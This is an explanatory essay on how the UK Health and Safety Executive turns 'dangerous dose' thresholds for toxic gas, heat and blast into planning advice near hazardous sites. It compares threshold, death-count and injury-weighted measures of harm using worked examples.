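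The method for calculating overpressure makes further simplifications. HSE's *Explosion Hazards Assessment* (2001) considered planning cases near sites that store liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), where HSE treated the blast as if no buildings or hills stood between the explosion and the proposed development. Unlike the gas and heat thresholds, the 140 mbar threshold uses only the peak pressure and not how long it lasts, although a longer push can bring down a wall that would survive a brief one. Overpressure also leaves out flying debris. The HSA used to regard projectiles as insignificant for planning, but now proposes to include them near pressure vessels such as LPG cylinders, because its old advice would not be correct there.

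### Deciding that the harms are equal

A chlorine load of 108,000 ppm²·min, a thermal dose of 1,000 tdu and an overpressure of 140 mbar are different physical quantities, so they are equivalent only if they cause the same level of harm. Nussey and colleagues accepted that HSE had to choose the values to achieve this, and argued that if it chose judiciously, it could add the separate risks into one total. They also admitted that the choice was difficult, because data were sparse and because it meant comparing lasting burn scars with gas injuries that may heal.

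The definition of a dangerous dose has four parts, but HSE has only one number to adjust for each hazard. It can choose the number so that about 1% of people die, but the amount of injury then depends on the hazard. HSE expects heat that kills 1–5% to put half of the people exposed in hospital. For three of his five building types, Crossthwaite set the chance of death in an explosion at half the chance of serious injury. On that assumption, a blast that killed 1% would seriously injure about 2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because needing hospital treatment is a looser test than serious injury, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. A gap also makes sense physically, because radiant heat burns everyone who stands in the open at the same distance, while a falling wall crushes the people under it and may leave those in the next room frightened but unhurt.

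HSE could match the three hazards on serious injuries instead, but then the deaths would differ. Judging two doses with different mixtures of death, scarring and temporary illness to be equally bad requires deciding how much each outcome matters.

The gas threshold used for comparison is also a matter of judgement. In *Implementing Art.12 of the Seveso II Directive*, a European Commission report on planning near hazardous sites, Basta, Struckl and Christou (2008) observed that toxic thresholds reflect several pragmatic considerations, unlike those for physical hazards. They compared American emergency thresholds for life-threatening one-hour exposures. For sulphur dioxide, one threshold is 15 ppm and another is 30 ppm, while HSE's dangerous dose over the same time is 279 ppm. The three figures serve different purposes, and emergency planners have reason to be more cautious, but if HSE had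 started from one of the American values, it would have needed a much lower thermal dose to match. The contrast with physical hazards seems fair for heat, but the blast threshold looks just as pragmatic as the toxic ones.

Even if heat and chlorine did exactly the same harm at the dangerous dose, their effects would diverge above it. Doubling the heat dose from 1,000 to 2,000 tdu raises the death toll from a few people to about half the population. For chlorine, HSE's two published loads imply that the same change takes about four and a half times the dangerous load. In *Recommendations on land use planning*, the Buncefield Board warned that two accidents with similar consequences in terms of dangerous dose could kill very different numbers of people, which it thought made gas and fire hard to compare, even within one site.

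Nussey and colleagues thought that the assumed failure rates were probably a more important source of error than the choice of equivalent doses. At the time, HSE assumed that an LPG tank would burst and produce a fireball about five times as often as a chlorine tank would fail completely. They may well have been right about the size of the error, particularly for fire. In their example of a tank 80% full of LPG, the risk from a fireball fell from 2.8 chances per million a year at 200 metres to 0.07 at 300, so a moderate error in the thermal dose would hardly move the boundary. For a small chlorine plant, the risk fell only from 13.5 to 3.7 over the same distance. But better records of tank failures can correct a failure rate, while the choice of equivalent doses depends partly on judgements that data can't settle, such as whether a permanent scar is worse than a month of breathlessness.

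When HSE adds the risks together, it counts every dangerous dose as one. Suppose a planned house has a yearly chance of 0.4 in a million of receiving a dangerous dose of heat and 0.5 in a million of receiving one of chlorine. The total is 0.9 in a million, just under HSE's 1989 figure of one in a million for ordinary housing. If HSE counted the burns as twice as bad as the gas injuries, the total would be 1.3 in a million, above that figure. HSE's method therefore includes a judgement about how severe one injury is compared with another, but because the doses carry equal weight by definition, nobody has had to write the weights down or defend them.

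## How does a dangerous dose become advice for or against a building?

HSE lists the accidents that could happen at a plant, estimates how often each would occur, and calculates where each would give people a dangerous dose. Combining these results gives the yearly chance that someone living at a given spot receives such a dose. HSE's computer program, RISKAT, does the calculation and gives the result in chances per million per year (cpm). HSE compares that chance with three fixed limits and looks up its advice in a table.

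### Adding up the risk at one house

In the procedure that Nussey and colleagues describe, an assessor chooses a representative set of accidents, from a pinhole in a pipe to a burst tank. The frequency of each usually comes from failure records at many similar plants. The assessor then estimates how fast and for how long the gas would escape, and a dispersion model calculates how the gas would thin out downwind. RISKAT then maps the area where a person would receive at least a dangerous dose. It repeats the calculation for several kinds of weather, and for people indoors and outdoors.

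A house within reach of the gas is in danger only if the wind blows towards it. RISKAT first treats every wind direction as equally likely, then uses local weather records to correct the result, so the risk extends further in the direction the wind usually blows.

Being indoors also makes a large difference. A short release can be dangerous outdoors but nearly harmless inside a house, because the gas takes time to build up there. For one chlorine plant, Nussey and colleagues assumed that residents spent 10% of their time outdoors and that the air in a house changed two or three times an hour. At two changes an hour, if the air mixes evenly, the concentration indoors reaches about 15% of the outdoor level after five minutes and 63% after half an hour.

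The table gives an invented example for one house near a chlorine plant. The middle columns give the chance that wind and weather bring a dangerous dose to the house if the accident happens.

| Accident | Frequency (cpm) | Chance of a dangerous dose outdoors | Chance of a dangerous dose indoors | Risk at the house (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts | 5 | 30% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Large hole in tank | 10 | 15% | 5% | 0.6 |
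| Tanker hose breaks | 80 | 10% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 2.0 |

For the burst tank, the calculation is 5 × [(0.1 × 0.30) + (0.9 × 0.10)] = 0.6. The total of 2 cpm means a resident would receive a dangerous dose about once in 500,000 years. The broken hose contributes most because it happens much more often than the other accidents, even though it endangers nobody indoors.

The real chlorine plant in the paper had more than 20 possible failures. These were the main contributions at four distances, in cpm:

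| Failure | Frequency | 100 m | 300 m | 500 m | 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm hole in a liquid pipe | 300 | 31.25 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanker hose fails, safety valves work | 88.6 | 9.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tank bursts | 4 | 1.18 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| All other failures | | 14.88 | 1.19 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 56.61 | 3.74 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Close to the plant, most of the risk comes from small, frequent leaks. A kilometre away, more than half comes from a tank bursting, which HSE expected to happen only four times in a million years. Few tanks have ever burst, so there is least evidence about the accidents that determine the outer boundary.

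Nussey and colleagues put the uncertainty in failure rates at a factor of ten or more, whereas changing the dispersion model usually altered the risk by a factor of no more than about two. If every failure at this plant were ten times as frequent as HSE assumed, the distance at which the risk falls to 1 cpm would grow from a little under 500 metres to more than a kilometre. HSE keeps its advice consistent by using a standard set of failure rates for all sites, but those rates could still be wrong.

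### Three lines on a map

HSE draws lines around the site where the risk of a dangerous dose is 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm. The inner zone lies within the 10 cpm line, the middle zone between 10 and 1, and the outer zone between 1 and 0.3. The outermost line marks the consultation distance, within which planners must ask HSE about new development. For the chlorine plant above, the interpolated distances to the three lines are roughly 220, 480 and 830 metres.

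In *HSE's Land Use Planning Advice to Local Planning Authorities*, the HSE engineer McCullough (2001) explained the reasoning behind these limits, as a personal view rather than HSE policy. Earlier official work had suggested that most people would regard a yearly risk of death below about one in a million as trivial. It was unclear whether this meant the risk to a typical person or to the most vulnerable, so HSE kept the figure but applied it to the risk of receiving a dangerous dose instead of the risk of death. This is stricter for an ordinary resident, who would probably survive the dose. The 10 cpm limit was for groups of 25 or more, because a group that size probably includes at least one highly vulnerable person.

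The zones depend on what the operator is allowed to store, even if the tanks are usually half empty. A company that wants smaller zones can give up some of that permission or improve the plant. *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001) describes a sulphur trioxide works whose owner planned a refurbishment costing about £16 million. The plans, which included double-walled tanks inside a building, would have cut the 10 cpm distance from 500 metres to 300. After discussions with HSE, the owner also agreed to raise the containment walls around the tanks and install automatic leak detection that would shut valves and pumps. These measures cut the distance to 100 metres. The 0.3 cpm distance fell from 1,600 metres to 650.

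### Why there is a line at 0.3

HSE uses the same dangerous dose for people who are more likely to die from it, such as care home residents, but lowers the permitted likelihood to 0.3 cpm. This lets HSE use one calculation and one map for every kind of building. A second dose would require a second toxicity figure for each gas, and the data are barely good enough for the first.

McCullough wrote that a dangerous dose would probably kill highly vulnerable people, and that HSE studies suggested a risk of about a third of a chance per million (cpm) would be trivial for them. That figure doesn't follow from the argument. Even if the dose were certain to kill a frail person, a 1 cpm chance of receiving it would mean a 1 cpm chance of death, which HSE already treated as trivial. Fairness is a separate reason for the stricter limit, since it narrows the gap in risk between frail people and everyone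 else.

HSE has sometimes ended the outer zone before the risk falls to 0.3 cpm. Around some pipelines carrying flammable fluids, the risk falls so slowly with distance that the full zone would be very large. McCullough explains that HSE therefore capped the zone at four thirds of the distance to the 1 cpm line. If that line were 150 metres from the pipe, the outer zone would end at 200 metres, even if the risk there were still 0.8 cpm. HSE would then not object to a school at 210 metres.

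### From zone to advice

HSE gives each proposed development one of four sensitivity levels:

- Level 1 is for working people, for example in a small factory.
- Level 2 is for the general public, for example in ordinary housing.
- Level 3 is for vulnerable people, for example in a primary school.
- Level 4 is for large Level 3 sites and for very large outdoor venues, for example a big hospital or a football ground.

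The level and the zone together determine HSE's advice:

| Sensitivity level | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not advise against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| 2 | Advises against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| 3 | Advises against | Advises against | Does not advise against |
| 4 | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

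The house in the invented example had a risk of 2 cpm, so it lies in the middle zone. If a developer wants to build 20 ordinary houses there, the plan is at Level 2 and HSE does not advise against it. A primary school on the same land is at Level 3, so HSE advises against it, even though the gas, the dose and the likelihood are the same.

A development's size and density can change its level. One or two houses are Level 1, 3 to 30 are Level 2, and more than 30 are Level 3. A plan for more than two homes is also Level 3 if it has more than 40 homes per hectare. A workplace moves up to Level 2 if any building holds 100 or more people or has three or more occupied storeys. A school moves up to Level 4 if its site is larger than 1.4 hectares, and a care home does if its site is larger than 0.25 hectares.

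These steps have odd results. HSE does not advise against a single new house in the inner zone, because it adds so few people, even though its residents would face a higher risk than anyone in the middle zone. HSE also accepts 30 houses at 9 cpm but advises against 31 houses at 1.1 cpm. Multiplying houses by risk gives 270 for the first plan and 34 for the second. Any rule with cut-offs treats some similar cases differently, but here HSE accepts the plan with about eight times the expected harm.

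The rule for neighbouring hazards is harder to defend. Within one site, HSE adds up the risks of all the accidents. If a development lies near two hazardous sites, HSE finds its zone for each site separately and uses the stricter one. Suppose a small primary school would face 0.9 cpm from each of two plants. The school is in the outer zone of both, so HSE does not advise against it. If one plant caused the same total of 1.8 cpm, the school would be in the middle zone and HSE would advise against it.

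If a development crosses a boundary, HSE normally treats all of it as lying in the inner zone. It makes an exception if less than 10% of the site is in that zone, or if that part contains only gardens, parking and similar uses. Developers can therefore change the advice by moving the buildings and putting the car park nearer the plant. HSE's *PADHI*, a 2003 guide to the method, encouraged them to look for such changes before applying.

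HSE made the advice this mechanical to save time. Local offices could already settle most cases from a simpler table, but sent a significant number to a central team of specialists, who took a long time over them. In 2002 HSE introduced a full set of rules that local staff could apply, and later put them online for councils. A web app has since replaced them, and developers can also use it for a fee.

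As of February 2026, HSE's latest listed revision to the rules was from April 2025. It added cycle paths, bridleways and footpaths to the Level 1 developments, provided they have no facilities where people gather. It did not change the three risk limits or the table above.

Because HSE only advises, a council may approve a building that HSE has advised against, although it must tell HSE first. In England and Wales, HSE can then ask the government to take over the decision, but it very rarely asks. In Scotland, the council must notify ministers, who can take over the case. HSE's advice still matters, because a court held in 1999 that councils should give "great weight" to the technical advice of bodies such as HSE. A review that HSE commissioned also found that planning appeals largely upheld HSE's policies on risk.

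### Zones drawn from one accident

HSE's older "protection" approach leaves likelihood out of the calculation. An assessor chooses one accident, works out how far a stated level of harm would reach, and draws a zone boundary at that distance. Three levels of harm, such as thermal doses of 1,800, 1,000 and 500 tdu, would give three zones from a single fireball.

HSE still sometimes used this approach after it began calculating risk. Carter and colleagues say that it sometimes set zones by distance alone where one accident clearly dominated. Their example is a small LPG depot where a jet of flame could burst the tank within about 15 minutes and cause a fireball. McCullough says HSE used the fireball radius to set the inner zone for some pipelines when the risk estimate was too uncertain.

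The protection approach avoids using failure rates, the least certain part of the calculation, but its result doesn't change when an operator makes an accident less likely. For one LPG tank, Nussey and colleagues assumed a fireball frequency of 10 cpm. With the tank 80% full, the risk was 10 cpm everywhere within 150 metres. If the fireball were the only danger and water sprays halved the chance of one, the highest risk anywhere would be 5 cpm and there would be no inner zone. Under the protection approach, the boundary would stay where it was because the fireball would be just as large.

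The assessor must also decide which accident to protect people from. A tank that is 40% full makes a smaller fireball than one that is 80% full, and a leak makes a smaller fire than either. Nobody draws zones around the worst event imaginable, so the choice always depends on a view of what is likely enough to plan for. A report for HSE on large petrol stores similarly concluded that any practicable approach to planning around them has to be based on risk, "either explicitly or implicitly". RISKAT at least makes the assumed likelihoods visible, so other people can dispute them.

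### Counting the people

The positions of the three lines on the map don't depend on how many people live nearby. HSE considers the number of people later, partly through the size limits in the sensitivity levels. It has also used several other methods to count them.

One method treated a development as equivalent to a number of houses. A person who spends one hour a week in a supermarket faces less than 1% of the risk to someone who lives on the same spot, but the supermarket may be full all day. Nussey and colleagues suggested that a shop with 200 customers at any time between 8 am and 8 pm might be equivalent to 20 houses. HSE would then probably advise against the shop where the risk to a resident was above 3 cpm.

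HSE later used a formula, the scaled risk integral, for cases that needed more thought. As Carter and colleagues define it, the risk integral takes the frequency of harming at least N people, multiplies it by N, and adds up the results for every value of N. If one accident would harm all n people in a development at once, with a frequency of R, the sum is:

risk integral = R × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + n) = R × n(n + 1)/2

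Dividing by the area of the development in hectares gives the scaled risk integral. For 30 houses with 2.5 people each, n is 75. At a risk of 1 cpm on 1.2 hectares, the formula gives 2,375, close to the roughly 2,500 that Carter and colleagues give for such an estate. HSE used 2,500 as the boundary for a significant risk.

Doubling the number of people makes the risk integral about four times as large, so one accident that harms 100 people counts for far more than 100 accidents that harm one person each. Before using the formula, HSE also counted each child or elderly person as two people and each worker as a quarter of a person. These weights depend on who is exposed and how many people are together, not on how badly each person is hurt, so a child who coughs for a day counts the same as a child who dies.

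The formula was stricter than today's table in some cases. For example, thirty houses on 1.2 hectares at 9 cpm would score about 21,000, more than eight times the boundary. HSE would probably have advised against them in 2001, but it does not advise against them under the present rules.

For a proposed new plant, HSE used an approximate version of the risk integral, based on the worst type of accident and counted in deaths. A plant that scored 10,000 or less needed no further study if no incompatible buildings were nearby. Carter and colleagues describe a maker of water treatment chemicals whose reactors scored 3.7 million, because a release could kill at least 250 people in the worst wind. The company could not reasonably make the reactors 400 times less likely to fail, so HSE worked backwards to find a safer quantity. With two tonnes of the toxic liquid propionitrile in each reactor, the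 score fell to 6,000.

None of these methods limits the total danger to everyone around an existing site. Nussey and colleagues thought such a limit would be hard to apply to individual plans. HSE might see 10,000 cases in 30 years, each adding a little to the national risk, and it had no obvious way to divide an acceptable total among them. The closest thing to a limit is the criterion in HSE's 2001 risk policy of 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years (200 cpm).

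O'Donnell's *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) reported HSE estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded this level. HSE's planning advice at the time took no account of how many people already lived near a site. HSE was testing ways to include them, with three councils and seven sites, and hoped to start doing so in 2010 or 2011. The present table still uses only the zone and the type and size of the new development, so a council can approve one acceptable estate after another while the possible death toll grows. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers how far plant operators must reduce risk, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions where societal risk is the only concern.

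It is also unclear what criterion those 50 or so sites exceeded. O'Donnell describes it in one place as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people, and in another as 50 deaths. If harm means receiving a dangerous dose, an accident could meet the first description without killing anyone.

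## How many deaths does a dangerous dose stand for?

HSE expects about 1% of people who receive exactly a dangerous dose to die. But its maps show the chance of receiving a dangerous dose or worse, and many of the people who receive at least that dose receive much more. If a chlorine cloud drifted over evenly spread homes, perhaps half of the people who received at least a dangerous dose would die. The proportion depends on the gas and on how close people live to the plant.

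### A second load and the curve between them

The second load in HSE's table, the SLOD (Significant Likelihood of Death) DTL, would kill half the people exposed. For chlorine, the SLOD DTL is 484,000 ppm²·min and the SLOT DTL is 108,000 ppm²·min, which correspond to 127 ppm and 60 ppm over a 30-minute exposure. HSE derives both in a similar way, and cites a 1996 paper by Franks, Harper and Bilo for more on the SLOD DTL.

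To estimate deaths at other loads, an analyst needs a probit. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes using probits to estimate the percentage of people killed by any combination of concentration and exposure time. The usual form assumes that people differ in the load that would kill them, and that the logarithms of those loads follow a bell curve. Two points are enough to fix such a curve, so HSE's two loads imply a probit for each gas, even though HSE avoids probits in its planning advice:

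share killed = Φ[ln(load ÷ SLOD DTL) ÷ σ]

σ = ln(SLOD DTL ÷ SLOT DTL) ÷ 2.326

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its middle. The number 2.326 appears because the lowest 1% of the curve ends 2.326 standard deviations below the middle. The spread, σ, measures how much people differ. For chlorine, the SLOD DTL is 4.48 times the SLOT DTL, so σ is ln(4.48) ÷ 2.326, or 0.645. A load of twice the SLOT DTL is 1.25 standard deviations below the middle, so it would kill about 11% of people.

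Toxicologists often write the same curve as a straight line, with a probit of 5 meaning that half the people die. For chlorine the line would be:

probit = –15.3 + 1.55 × ln(c²t)

The slope of 1.55 is 1/σ. A chapter on log-probit analysis from the US National Academies gives the same relation between slope and spread. Its example uses base-10 logarithms and a slope of 5, so cutting the exposure tenfold lowers the result by five standard deviations. If the original exposure affected half the population, the lower one would affect fewer than one person in a million.

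The next table applies this method to five gases. The percentages are an illustration based on HSE's loads, and HSE does not publish them.

| Gas | n | SLOD DTL ÷ SLOT DTL | Deaths at twice the SLOT load | Deaths at twice the SLOT concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 1 | 1.75 | 71% | 71% |
| Chlorine | 2 | 4.5 | 11% | 43% |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 4 | 7.5 | 6% | 81% |
| Carbon dioxide | 8 | 10 | 5% | over 99% |
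| Arsine | 2 | 16 | 4% | 12% |

Each gas kills 1% of people at its SLOT load, but twice that load kills 71% with hydrogen fluoride and only 4% with arsine. Two houses with the same risk of "a dangerous dose or worse" could therefore have very different risks of death.

Because of the exponent n, doubling the concentration multiplies the load by four for chlorine and arsine, and by 256 for carbon dioxide. Raising the concentration of carbon dioxide by about a third is therefore enough to raise the death rate from 1% to half, although the loads alone suggest a wide margin between the two. The last column is a better guide to what happens as people get closer to a leak, because it is mainly the concentration that changes.

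### How much of the curve is evidence?

Arsine's gentle curve is probably weak evidence about arsine itself. Its two loads differ by a factor of almost exactly 16, which suggests that HSE divided the LC50 by 4, as with sulphur dioxide. If so, nobody measured how steeply deaths rise with the dose of arsine, and the 4% in the table follows from the default.

Some other pairs of loads are hard to accept as two points on one curve. For nicotine, the SLOD DTL is about 183 times the SLOT DTL, so a hundred times the dangerous dose would still leave most people alive. For nitric oxide the ratio is 1.16, so a 16% increase in the load would raise deaths from 1% to 50%. HSE gives sodium methoxide the same SLOT DTL as methanol but ten times the SLOD DTL, although it says elsewhere in the table to treat the two substances alike. That looks like a misprint, and it would badly distort any curve drawn through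 the two values.

Toxicity tests use nearly uniform animals in controlled conditions, while a real cloud reaches a mixed and panicking population. Nussey and colleagues listed this difference among the main uncertainties in toxicity. Because people vary much more than laboratory animals, a curve fitted to animals is likely to be too steep for people. If the chlorine SLOD DTL is right but people vary twice as much as the fitted curve implies, a dangerous dose would kill about 12% of them instead of 1%. People who received several times the dangerous dose would have a somewhat better chance of surviving than the steep curve would give them.

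How hard people breathe could matter even more. Nussey and colleagues compared several published estimates of the chlorine load that kills half of those exposed. The estimate was 1,325,000 ppm²·min for an average population at ordinary activity levels, about 282,000 for people walking at four miles an hour, and 53,000 for people panicking. The last figure is about half of HSE's dangerous dose, so if it is right, a dangerous dose of chlorine would kill more than half of a panicking crowd.

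Imbrechts (2019), in *The use of probit functions for toxic substances in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that probits have a large effect on the calculated risk even though they rest on many assumptions about animal experiments. This is a good reason to distrust a precise death toll, but a weaker reason to stop at the dangerous dose without estimating deaths, because converting a dangerous dose into deaths requires the same assumptions.

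### What a planning limit means as a risk of death

Nussey and colleagues also calculated the risk, at their small chlorine plant, of receiving a load that gives at least an even chance of death. The table compares this risk with the risk of a dangerous dose, both in cpm, using two of the published estimates of the load.

| Distance | Dangerous dose | Even chance of death, people walking fast | Even chance of death, ordinary activity |
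|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 56.6 | 46.4 | 24.7 |
| 200 m | 13.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| 300 m | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.54 |
| 500 m | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

HSE's present SLOD DTL for chlorine lies between the two estimates, so the risk of receiving it should lie between the last two columns. That is 44% to 82% of the risk of a dangerous dose at 100 metres, and 14% to 37% at 300 metres. At 1,000 metres, with people walking fast, it is about 11%. The proportion falls with distance because even a modest leak can give people close to the plant many times the dangerous dose, while further away only the largest releases reach the threshold, and most of them don't exceed it by much.

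Only the broad pattern is reliable. At 750 metres, Nussey and colleagues give a risk of 0.34 cpm for the panic load and 0.39 cpm for the dangerous dose. The panic load is smaller than the dangerous dose, so people should receive it more often and its risk should be higher. The two sets of calculations must have differed in some other way as well.

At the outer edge of the middle zone, the risk of a dangerous dose is 1 cpm. If everyone who received one had a 1% chance of dying, the risk of death there would be 0.01 cpm. If the risk of a half-lethal load reasonably approximates the risk of death, the figures for 500 metres, which is close to that edge, suggest a risk of death between 0.1 and 0.5 cpm.

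If a dangerous dose killed 1% of the people who received it, the limit would be a hundred times stricter than the one-in-a-million risk of death from which HSE took the figure. At this plant, the limit is probably only two to eight times stricter. That margin is still useful for an average resident, but most of it could be lost for someone who is frail or panics.

The proportion of people who die varies with the gas, the distance and the mix of large and small leaks, so multiplying every HSE contour by the same fraction would understate the risk of death in some places and overstate it in others.

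### Counting deaths for a safety report

Operators need numbers of casualties for their safety reports, and HSE offers them a short cut for toxic gases:

- People inside the SLOD contour, the line where the load equals the SLOD DTL, count as deaths.
- People between the SLOD and SLOT contours count as injuries, serious or minor.

Some people inside the SLOD contour will survive, and some outside it will die. The shortcut assumes that these two groups are about the same size, so the operator can estimate deaths by counting everyone inside the contour, without using a probit. HSE therefore uses one threshold for planning advice and two for casualty estimates. Carter and colleagues used the same shortcut to estimate 250 deaths from a reactor failure at the water treatment chemicals works, counting the people who would receive a dose that kills half of those exposed to it.

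A simple cloud shows how well the two groups balance. Suppose the cloud spreads downwind in a wedge and its concentration falls to a quarter whenever the distance from the source doubles, roughly the rate implied by Pape and Nussey's chlorine plant. Suppose also that everyone is outdoors for the same length of time and homes are evenly spread right up to the source. Then the area where the cloud reaches at least a given concentration doubles when that concentration is halved.

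| Gas | Deaths counted per 100 people inside the SLOT contour | Deaths expected from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 57 | 59 |
| Chlorine | 47 | 50 |
| Arsine | 25 | 30 |

The last column includes deaths outside the SLOT contour, but these total well under one for each gas. The short cut undercounts slightly because there is more land outside the SLOD contour than inside, so the deaths outside outnumber the survivors inside. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the loads.

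These percentages are higher than those at a typical house, because houses are some distance from the chlorine tank. If the nearest homes were halfway to the SLOT contour, about a third of the residents who received at least a dangerous dose of chlorine would die, still far more than 1%.

### Where the short cut fails

HSE limits the rule to evenly distributed populations. In its offshore guidance, it uses the same balancing argument and recommends the rule for large or dispersed groups whose exposure falls with distance from the source. The table below shows why these conditions matter, using the same simple cloud at increasing distances from the source. The SLOT contour is 1,000 metres from the source for all three gases, and the percentages again come from the fitted curves.

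| Distance | Hydrogen fluoride | Chlorine | Arsine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | over 99% die | 98% | 50% |
| 600 m | 97% | 80% | 27% |
| 700 m | 74% | 45% | 13% |
| 800 m | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| 900 m | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 m | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For chlorine, the SLOD contour is at about 687 metres. Suppose the only homes under the cloud are on an estate at 700 metres, where 300 people live. The estate is just outside the contour, so the operator would report no deaths and 300 injuries, while the curve predicts about 136 deaths. If the estate were at 660 metres, the operator would report 300 deaths, while the curve predicts about 180. Moving the estate 40 metres closer therefore raises the reported deaths from 0 to 300, but raises the predicted deaths by only about a third.

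The same thing can happen with a school or a block of flats, or on an offshore platform where most of the crew shelter in one place. Everyone receives a similar dose, so there is no second group further away to balance the first. An operator with a few dense clusters of people nearby would do better to use a probit for each cluster, even though a probit looks more precise than it is. The two-contour method depends on the toxicity data at least as much, and near the boundary a modest error in the load produces a very large error in the count.

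People indoors need separate contours, so HSE tells operators to work out the outdoor concentration that would give someone inside a building a SLOT or SLOD load. For example, if chlorine stays at a steady concentration for 30 minutes outside a house whose air changes twice an hour, residents who go out into clean air as soon as the cloud has passed receive about 17% of the outdoor load. An outdoor concentration of 127 ppm would kill half the people outdoors, but it would take about 310 ppm to kill half of those inside. In the simple cloud, with 10% of people outdoors, an operator who ignored this shelter would report about twice as many deaths.

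The injury count also has a sharp cutoff at the SLOT contour, which HSE calls a "pragmatic limit for injuries". The operator counts nobody beyond it as hurt, but a substantial fraction of people at the contour need medical attention, and that need cannot suddenly stop a few metres further out. In the simple cloud, the area where people breathe between half the SLOT concentration and the full concentration is as large as the area inside the contour. In a 30-minute chlorine release, the operator's figures would leave out everyone in that outer area, where people would breathe between 30 and 60 ppm.

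## What would injury weighting say about the same accidents?

HSE asks chemical plant operators how many people an accident would kill and how many it would injure, and keeps the two numbers separate. Britain's railways use injury weighting to add deaths and injuries together, so that one total can cover an accident that kills a few people and another that injures many.

The rail industry calls its total fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), a membership body for rail companies, lists the current weights in *GB mainline railway*. One death counts the same as 8 "specified" injuries to workers (such as an amputation or a broken leg), 40 injuries that send a passenger or member of the public straight to hospital, 100 that keep a worker off normal duties for more than a week, or 1,000 lesser injuries. Shock counts even without physical injury, at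 100 cases to a death if it keeps workers off duty for more than a week and 1,000 otherwise. An accident that killed one passenger, sent 20 to hospital and bruised 50 would come to 1 + 20/40 + 50/1,000 = 1.55 fatality-equivalents.

### One formula for every method

Every way of counting harm described so far fits one formula:

total harm = Σ f(severity), added up over everyone exposed

The function f turns what happened to one person into a number, and the methods differ only in its shape:

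- Counting deaths sets f at 1 for a person who dies and 0 for everyone else.
- A harm threshold sets f at 1 for anyone who reaches the threshold and 0 for everyone else.
- Injury weighting raises f in steps, from 0 for an unhurt person, through a fraction for each grade of injury, to 1 for a death.

A threshold is therefore also a weighting. It gives a person who survives a dangerous dose the same weight of 1 as a person who dies from it, even though nobody at HSE thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

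"Severity" means the dose in HSE's method and the outcome in the other two. An analyst can put them on one scale by working out the average outcome at each dose. The next table shows this average for chlorine, using the curve fitted earlier to HSE's two loads. The calculation treats every survivor as having an injury worth 0.1 of a death, which probably overstates the harm at the lowest dose, where only some people are seriously injured.

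| Chlorine load | Threshold | Deaths only | Deaths plus injuries at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the SLOT DTL | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| SLOT DTL | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Twice the SLOT DTL | 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| SLOD DTL (4.5 times) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ten times the SLOT DTL | 1 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The threshold column goes from 0 to 1 at a dose where the other two columns hardly change, then stays at 1 while the chance of death rises from 1% to 89%.

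### Two invented releases

Suppose release A gives 1,000 people a dangerous dose and 400 of them die, while release B gives 2,000 people a dangerous dose and 20 of them die. The same chlorine plant could cause both. In the previous section's simple cloud, with its SLOT contour at 1,000 metres, the people in A would be on an estate about 715 metres from the tank, and those in B would be on a larger estate at the contour.

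By the threshold, B is twice as bad as A, because twice as many people received a dangerous dose. By deaths, A is twenty times as bad as B. With a weight of 0.1 for every survivor, the totals are:

A = 400 + (600 × 0.1) = 460

B = 20 + (1,980 × 0.1) = 218

Release A is still worse than release B under this weighting, but only about twice as bad, compared with twenty times as bad when counting deaths.

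The ranking depends on the weight. If each survivor counts as w, the two totals are equal when:

400 + 600w = 20 + 1,980w

This gives w = 380/1,380, or about 0.28. Below that weight A is worse, and above it B is worse. Counting deaths is the same as setting w at 0, and counting dangerous doses is the same as setting it at 1, so both methods implicitly use a weight at one end of the range.

Giving every survivor the same weight also understates how bad A is compared with B. People who survived a cloud that killed four in ten would probably be in a worse state than people who survived one that killed one in a hundred. Suppose 300 of A's survivors have injuries as bad as the railways' specified grade, 250 go to hospital with something less serious, and 50 are only slightly hurt. For B, suppose the numbers are 200, 800 and 980. If we apply the rail weights of 1/8, 1/40 and 1/1,000 to anyone with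 such an injury, A comes to about 444 fatality-equivalents and B to about 66, which makes A nearly seven times as bad.

The same difference appears in the risk to one resident. If each release happens once in a million years and reaches everyone on its estate, residents of both estates have a 1 cpm risk of a dangerous dose, and HSE's map would show the same risk for both. Their risks of death are 0.4 and 0.01 cpm. If each injury counts as 0.1 of a death, the weighted risks are 0.46 and 0.11 cpm.

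The methods do not always disagree. If N people receive a dangerous dose and a proportion p of them die, the weighted total is:

N × [p + w(1 − p)]

When p is the same for two accidents, the part in square brackets is also the same, so the accident that reaches more people is worse by every method. Counting the people over a threshold therefore ranks accidents well as long as a similar share of those people die each time. A and B are a severe test of this count because p is 40% in one and 1% in the other.

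### Where a weight comes from

One way to find a weight is to ask people what they would give up to avoid an injury. O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues (1992), in *The Value of Road Safety*, reported a national survey that did this for the British government in the summer of 1991. Interviewers first asked people to rank cards describing ten outcomes, from normal health through road injuries to death. They then asked one of two kinds of question.

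About 400 people answered "standard gamble" questions, which asked them to imagine having a particular injury and being offered a treatment that would either restore them to normal health or kill them. The weight is the highest chance of death a person would accept, so someone who would risk at most a 12% chance of death to be rid of an injury values it at 0.12 of a death. Another 400 or so answered "contingent valuation" questions, which asked how much they would pay each year for a safety feature that made an injury or a death slightly less likely.

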